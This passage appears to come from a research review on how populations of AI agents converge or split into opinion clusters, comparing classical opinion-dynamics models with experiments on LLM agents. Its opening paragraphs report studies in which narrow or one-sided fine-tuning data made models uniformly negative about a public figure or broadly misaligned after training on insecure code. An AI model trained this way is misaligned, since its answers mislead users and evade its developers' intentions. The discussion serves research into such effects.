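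The share of bad data in the whole training set can be the wrong number to measure. In *Propaganda AI* (2025), a quarter of the training examples were about one public figure, all of them negative, and the rest covered unrelated topics. The model became uniformly negative about that figure. This would be expected from training with cross-entropy loss, because the unrelated examples did not train the model to answer questions about the figure differently. Similarly, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to harmful training data reduced misalignment only slightly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of harmful data, so the effect can rise and then fall as the harmful share grows.

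The number of examples is also a poor guide to how much they change a model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% by training it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. If each example had equal weight in an average, so few would have changed the model very little. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so its answers to general questions had recovered more than its coding had.

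## How would each rule split a population into clusters?

Fine-tuning can set the default that a group of agents shares, but where the group ends up also depends on how its members influence one another. A cluster is a group of agents whose scores have settled close together and apart from the rest. The rules predict different clusters:

| Rule | Where the population ends | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
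| DeGroot | One cluster, at a weighted average of the starting scores | Influence can travel from every agent to every other |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | A lasting spread, narrower than at the start | Agents keep a pull toward their initial scores |
| Averaging with a strong default | One cluster near the default, whatever the start | All agents share the default and have no lasting anchor |
| Bounded confidence | About 1/(2ε) clusters on a scale from 0 to 1 | Scores start evenly spread and agents meet in random pairs |
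| Voter and majority rules | One cluster at a position that some agents already held, or local domains | Domains persist on some networks |
| Argument exchange | One cluster, or two at opposite extremes | Two camps form when agents mostly talk to like-minded partners |
| Bayesian updating | One cluster, or growing disagreement | Disagreement can grow when agents start with different priors |

### Averaging, anchors and defaults

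Under the DeGroot model, a population stays divided only if some groups receive no influence from the rest, but weak links can delay agreement for a long time. Suppose two groups each agree internally, and every agent gives 1% of its weight to the other group. The gap between the groups shrinks by 2% a round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve. An experimenter who stopped after ten rounds would still see 82% of the original gap and might report two stable clusters.

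The Friedkin-Johnsen model can keep such a division permanently. If each agent gives a share g to its initial score and divides the rest equally among all agents, it settles at

g × (its initial score) + (1 − g) × (the initial mean)

With g = 0.2, the anchor preserves clusters but doesn't create them. Agents spread evenly from 0 to 100 end up spread evenly from 40 to 60, while two camps at 0 and 100 end up at 40 and 60.

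This model predicts that agents will end further apart if they respond less to their neighbours. Yang found some support for this in groups arranged in a ring. The final spread was 6.9 points for Claude, which responds weakly to a neighbour's number, and 4.9 for DeepSeek, which responds strongly. But when every agent was linked to every other, the order reversed, with spreads of 0.2 for Claude and 3.6 for DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only three runs.

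If agents share a strong default, two groups that never exchange messages will both end at that default. Under the DeGroot model, each group would settle at its own average, so comparing two isolated groups is one of the simplest ways to test the two rules.

Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 agents on four kinds of network. Changing the network moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents, using functions fitted to each model's responses, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final mean. This is consistent with a balanced DeGroot model, in which connectivity affects only how fast agents agree and not the value they agree on, although Dhayalkar takes it as a failure of classical theory. The better evidence against plain averaging is that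 the final mean barely depended on the starting mean for three of the eight models.

Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a confidence of 0.95. For Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%, although the fixed agents hardly moved the final mean. This drop may not mean that the population fragmented, because a run counted as consensus only if the standard deviation was below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the fixed agents, a population in which the other 90% agreed perfectly on a value below 0.55 would fail the test.

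### How many clusters does bounded confidence leave?

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, agents meet in random pairs. If their scores start evenly spread from 0 to 1, simulations end with about 1/(2ε) clusters, where ε is the confidence bound, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007). Rounded down, that is one cluster for a bound of 0.3, two for 0.2 and five for 0.1. On a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as long, the formula becomes 1/ε, as in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026).

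The splitting starts at the ends of the scale. An agent near 0 can only meet agents above it, so it moves inward, and scores pile up a short way from the edge. The pile draws in agents from both sides until a gap opens beyond it, then the process repeats further in. Each cluster therefore takes up about two confidence bounds of the scale. In *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner calculated this width as 2.155 bounds when the starting range is wide. They also found tiny clusters between the major ones, with roughly one agent for every 7,000 in a major cluster, so small experiments will rarely show them.

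The number of clusters changes suddenly at certain bounds. Ben-Naim and colleagues calculated that the central cluster splits in two when the starting range is more than 3.74 times the bound. On a scale from 0 to 1, this happens when the bound is below about 0.267, so a bound of 0.27 would leave one major cluster and a bound of 0.26 would leave two. In a small population, chance would also affect the result, so repeated runs near this threshold should sometimes give one major cluster and sometimes two.

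The 1/(2ε) rule also depends on who meets whom. Lorenz reports that a population reaches consensus at bounds above about 0.19 under the Hegselmann-Krause model, where each agent averages over everyone within the bound at once. A bound of 0.2 therefore leaves one cluster under Hegselmann-Krause and two under Deffuant-Weisbuch. If each agent has links to only a few others, the Hegselmann-Krause threshold rises to about 0.5. Mixing bounds can help agents agree. Under Deffuant-Weisbuch, a population in which some agents have a bound of 0.11 and the rest have 0.22 can reach consensus, although neither bound would be wide enough alone.

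The assumption that scores start evenly spread will often be wrong for AI agents. Agents that run on the same model and have no assigned views probably start close together, and if all their scores are within the bound of one another, they form one cluster.

Sources that never change their position also change the prediction. Zheng and Porter added two media sources with opposite, fixed positions, and let agents consult them in a tenth of interactions, usually choosing the one nearer their own view. Their simulations ended with one or two major clusters and never three. A large cluster could drift toward one source, even though both were equally strong. Two opposed notes in a shared memory might have the same effect, and an experimenter could mistake the drift for a model default.

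### Consensus and local domains under copying

Agents that copy one another can settle only on positions that someone already holds. Starnini and colleagues explain that under the voter rule, in a finite, fully connected population with two opinions, one opinion eventually takes over. Each opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share, and the expected time to consensus grows in proportion to the number of agents. On small-world networks, which combine many local links with a few long-range ones, neighbouring agents form domains of shared opinion, and opposing domains can coexist for a long time. The domains are larger when long-range links are rarer.

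The majority rule is faster and more predictable. If randomly chosen groups with an odd number of members repeatedly adopt their majority's opinion, everyone ends up with the opinion that most of the population held at the start, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

Groups with an even number of members can tie, and the rule for ties can decide the outcome. If groups of four keep the status quo whenever they tie, the alternative wins only if more than 77% of agents favour it at the start. Agents that fell back on their model's default when their peers were evenly split would give that default the same advantage.

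### How do two extreme camps form?

Averaging can leave two camps within the agents' initial range, while argument exchange can push camps beyond it. Mäs and Flache's main model can settle only into complete consensus or a split into camps at −1 and +1. Which one the agents reach depends on homophily, the tendency to interact with similar others. An agent's chance of picking a partner is proportional to their similarity raised to the power h, so with h = 3, a partner who is half as similar is an eighth as likely to be picked.

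Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations of 20 agents at each strength of homophily, h. Every run with h below 3 ended in consensus. One run split at h = 3, and splits became more common as h increased.

A population can split even if its agents all agree at first. In another simulation, 100 agents all started at 0, each with five reasons for and five against, drawn at random from a larger pool. With h = 9, some agents happened to pick up an extra reason for one side, then talked mostly to others who leaned the same way and heard more reasons for it. After about 300 updates per agent, the population had almost entirely split into two extreme camps of similar size. Averaging agents that all started at 0 would have stayed there.

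Limiting whom agents listen to therefore has different effects under different rules. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) describes a simpler version of the model, with only three reasons on each side, that still produces two extreme camps when a confidence bound replaces homophily. If agents instead exchange scores and average them, the same kind of bound leaves moderate clusters.

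Camps can also form with weaker homophily if agents more readily accept reasons that fit their attitudes. In *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022), a fairly strict limit on whom agents listened to still led to moderate consensus, but a slight bias of this kind made two camps the most likely result.

A split into two camps isn't always stable. *Opinion dynamics in two dimensions* (2018) discusses a related model in which like-minded agents strengthen each other's views and opposed agents compromise. A small imbalance between the camps could tip the whole population to one extreme, but both camps could last when agents interacted only with neighbours on a grid.

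Bayesian agents can also form extreme camps. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Agents with different priors can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If one agent initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.2, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 in its favor raises those probabilities to 0.94 and 0.80. More evidence of this kind would bring their probabilities closer together.

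Disagreement between agents grows if they have different beliefs about a source's reliability. Suppose two agents both start at 0.5, but one thinks the source is right 80% of the time and the other thinks it is right only 20% of the time. When the source supports a claim, they move to 0.8 and 0.2. After a second, independent report, they are at 0.94 and 0.06. An observer who saw only their scores couldn't tell this process from an exchange of arguments.

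### Which observations separate the rules?

Two camps could therefore result from anchored agents that started apart, a confidence bound, local copying, one-sided arguments, different priors, or distancing, in which agents move away from views they dislike. One cluster is even less informative, because every rule here except Friedkin-Johnsen can produce it from a spread of views. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to change the starting conditions and follow individual agents.

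| Rule | Does the final mean follow the starting mean? | Can scores leave the initial range? | How does an agent change? | Where do small differences matter most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen | Yes, if influence is balanced | No | Part of the way | Nowhere in particular |
| Averaging with a strong default | No | Yes, toward the default | Part of the way, even alone | Nowhere in particular |
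| Bounded confidence | Yes, in paired meetings | No | Part of the way, within the bound | Near the bound |
| Voter | Only on average over many runs | No | All the way | Nowhere in particular |
| Majority | No, the larger side wins | No | All the way | Near an even split |
| Argument exchange | Not reliably | Yes | When it hears a new reason | Near an even balance of reasons |
| Bayesian updating | No, it depends on the evidence | Yes | By the strength of the evidence | Nowhere in particular |

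Yang's test of the starting mean can distinguish averaging from a default, but it can distinguish averaging from copying only if the experimenter looks at individual runs.

Neither copying nor averaging the agents' own scores can produce a score outside the initial range. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12, the gap between the highest and lowest score widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model. It never widened under the DeGroot rule with the same meetings. Drift toward a default could explain much of this, so an experimenter should choose starting scores on both sides of the default. If scores still leave the range, new reasons, combined evidence or distancing become more likely explanations.

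An experimenter can't set a language model's confidence bound but can change how far apart the agents start. If the bound is 0.2, agents whose starting scores cover a range of 0.7, or 3.5 times the bound, should form one major cluster. Widening the range to 0.8, or four times the bound, should produce two. Under the DeGroot model, the same change would only make agreement take slightly longer. AI agents seem to respond gradually less to scores further from their own, so the number of clusters may change less sharply than in the standard bounded-confidence model.

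### What have populations of AI agents done?

When Yang's six-agent groups argued in prose, only those running on Claude and GPT-5.5 converged, while the other three models' groups stayed split. The same division between models appeared on sparser networks, in groups of ten and with a lopsided start. For the two models that converged, the network affected how close the agents came to agreement in four rounds. Their final spread was about 35 points when each agent had two neighbours in a ring, 8 with four neighbours and at most 5 when every agent was connected to every other.

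Averaging predicts this order. If six agents each give half the weight to their own view and divide the rest among their neighbours, the slowest-fading disagreement falls to 32%, 6% and 3% of its initial size on the three networks.

Weak responses are a simpler explanation than bounded confidence for the groups that stayed split, although the results look like bounded-confidence clusters. In prose, these three models barely responded to a group, and agents that don't respond preserve any starting division. Across 16 models, those that responded more strongly to a group tended to end with a smaller spread (correlation −0.70). Mixtral 8x22B was an exception because its groups stayed apart even though it responded strongly.

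Yang also set up two communities, one with low scores and one with high scores. Under ordinary prompts, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its starting size for all five models. When Yang prompted agents to favour views that confirmed their own, the gap ended at 102% to 109%. This is close to the 100% that bounded confidence predicts, but the instruction almost guarantees that result. Argument exchange would predict a widening gap if each community had new reasons to share, but copies of one model may have had few.

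*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) started populations from a neutral position, and all of them were still close together after 30 rounds. This doesn't rule out argument exchange, because Mäs and Flache's neutral population needed about ten times as many updates per agent to split, and its agents held different reasons from the start.

Other populations in that study began with assigned sides. Without messages from peers, every agent stayed on its side. Discussion broke down the division for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash. The typical Claude agent moved 0.22 units without discussion and 0.53 with it, and a fifth of the Claude agents crossed the midpoint during discussion. Drift toward a default is unlikely to explain most of the change, since it would also have occurred without peers.

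Cau and colleagues placed 100 agents on networks with five levels of homophily and had them debate whether the Ship of Theseus remains the same ship. Half began by strongly agreeing that it does and half by strongly disagreeing. Agents running on Llama 3.2 moved toward agreement, and did so faster when the two sides had more contact. Agents running on Gemma 3 kept the initial split at every level of homophily. When the researchers told each agent what its neighbours thought, the Gemma agents also moved toward agreement on networks with more contact between the sides.

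The runs that began with unequal sides are more informative. When only 10% of Llama agents began in agreement and the network maximised contact between the sides, "agree" still became the most common position. Equal-weight averaging would have left the group near strong disagreement, and a majority rule would have moved it all the way there. A default towards agreement, or a habit of accepting whatever claim is under discussion, fits this result better.

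The study can't test whether like-minded agents make one another more extreme, because its algorithm leaves both opinions unchanged whenever two agents agree. It's therefore unclear why some of Llama's agents changed their opinions in the networks with complete homophily, where everyone on each side started with the same opinion. Under the published algorithm, they could change only if at least a few links joined the two sides.

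Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found the clearest movement toward extremes. When 100 simulated users discussed remote work without any recommendation algorithm, the variance of their opinions ended at 0.64 on average, on a scale where it can't exceed 1. The initial variance was probably nearer 0.2, because the starting opinions followed bell curves scaled so that the most extreme agent sat at an end of the scale. Recommending new connections or showing posts to more users raised the final variance by another 0.05 to 0.12. Part of this increase came from agents reading more posts. Among runs with equal numbers of posts read, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

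Under the DeGroot model, more contact should usually bring agents together faster, so these results are evidence against it. The camps likely formed at least partly because agents distanced themselves from opposing posts, but the agents' prompt had listed this as a possible reaction, so the camps may depend on that prompt.

In a second experiment, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues started two blocks of 20 agents at −1 and +1. Adding links within the blocks changed how polarization developed, even though the links between blocks stayed the same. They argue that the standard numerical models can't capture this, but whether they can depends on how agents divide their attention. If agents follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model with g = 0.1 and divide the remaining weight equally among their neighbours, more links within a block leave less weight for the other block. With the three link densities in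 the experiment, about 16%, 42% and 58% of the initial gap would remain.

### Populations built on one model or several

Agents that run on the same model share a default and know much the same arguments, and they start with similar views unless someone assigns them different ones. This favours a single cluster under each rule. Agents that average have only small differences to remove, and agents that copy have few other positions to adopt. Agents that exchange arguments will mostly hear reasons they already know. Bayesian agents would have similar priors and should agree.

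Different prompts can still separate copies of one model. In Dhayalkar's simulations for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with identical networks and starting scores, the final mean was 0.30 when agents stated their views assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. Two teams could therefore end up in different clusters just because their writing styles differ.

With several models, the defaults themselves can create clusters. Suppose half the agents run on a model with default d₁ and half on one with default d₂. Each agent gives a share q to the population's mean, h to its own default and the rest to its current score. Once the scores settle, the gap between the two halves is

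(h/(q + h)) × (d₂ − d₁)

If the two halves have defaults of 20 and 80, with q = 0.3 and h = 0.1, they settle at 42.5 and 57.5. With the shares Probine and colleagues estimated for Llama on gun control (q = 0.004 and h = 0.29), they would stay within one point of their defaults.

Under bounded confidence, the models would stay apart only if their defaults differed by more than the bound, and even then agents running on a third model with a default in between might bring them together. Under the voter rule, a model's position would win with a probability equal to its share of the agents, so adding copies of one model would raise its chances.

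Agents might also give less weight to others that run on a different model. Starnini and colleagues describe a majority rule with two fixed classes of agents, which could stand for two models. Groups of three always adopt their majority's opinion if all members belong to one class, but mixed groups do so only with a certain probability. If that probability is below 1/9, each class can settle on a different opinion, and the time to escape the split grows exponentially with population size.

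Argument exchange can have more effect in a mixed population, because different models may know different reasons. If agents talk across models, those reasons can spread to everyone. If they mostly talk to copies of themselves, each model's agents may collect reasons that favor one side, and the population could split into extreme camps. Bayesian agents on different models may have different priors and so disagree for longer, but any agreement they reach is better evidence than agreement among copies.

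Each AI population described above ran on a single model, so these populations can't test the predictions. An experimenter could mix two models with different defaults and randomly assign starting views so that each view is equally common in both models. If the agents cluster by model, the models' defaults or priors are probably responsible. If they cluster by starting view, anchors or confidence bounds are more likely causes.
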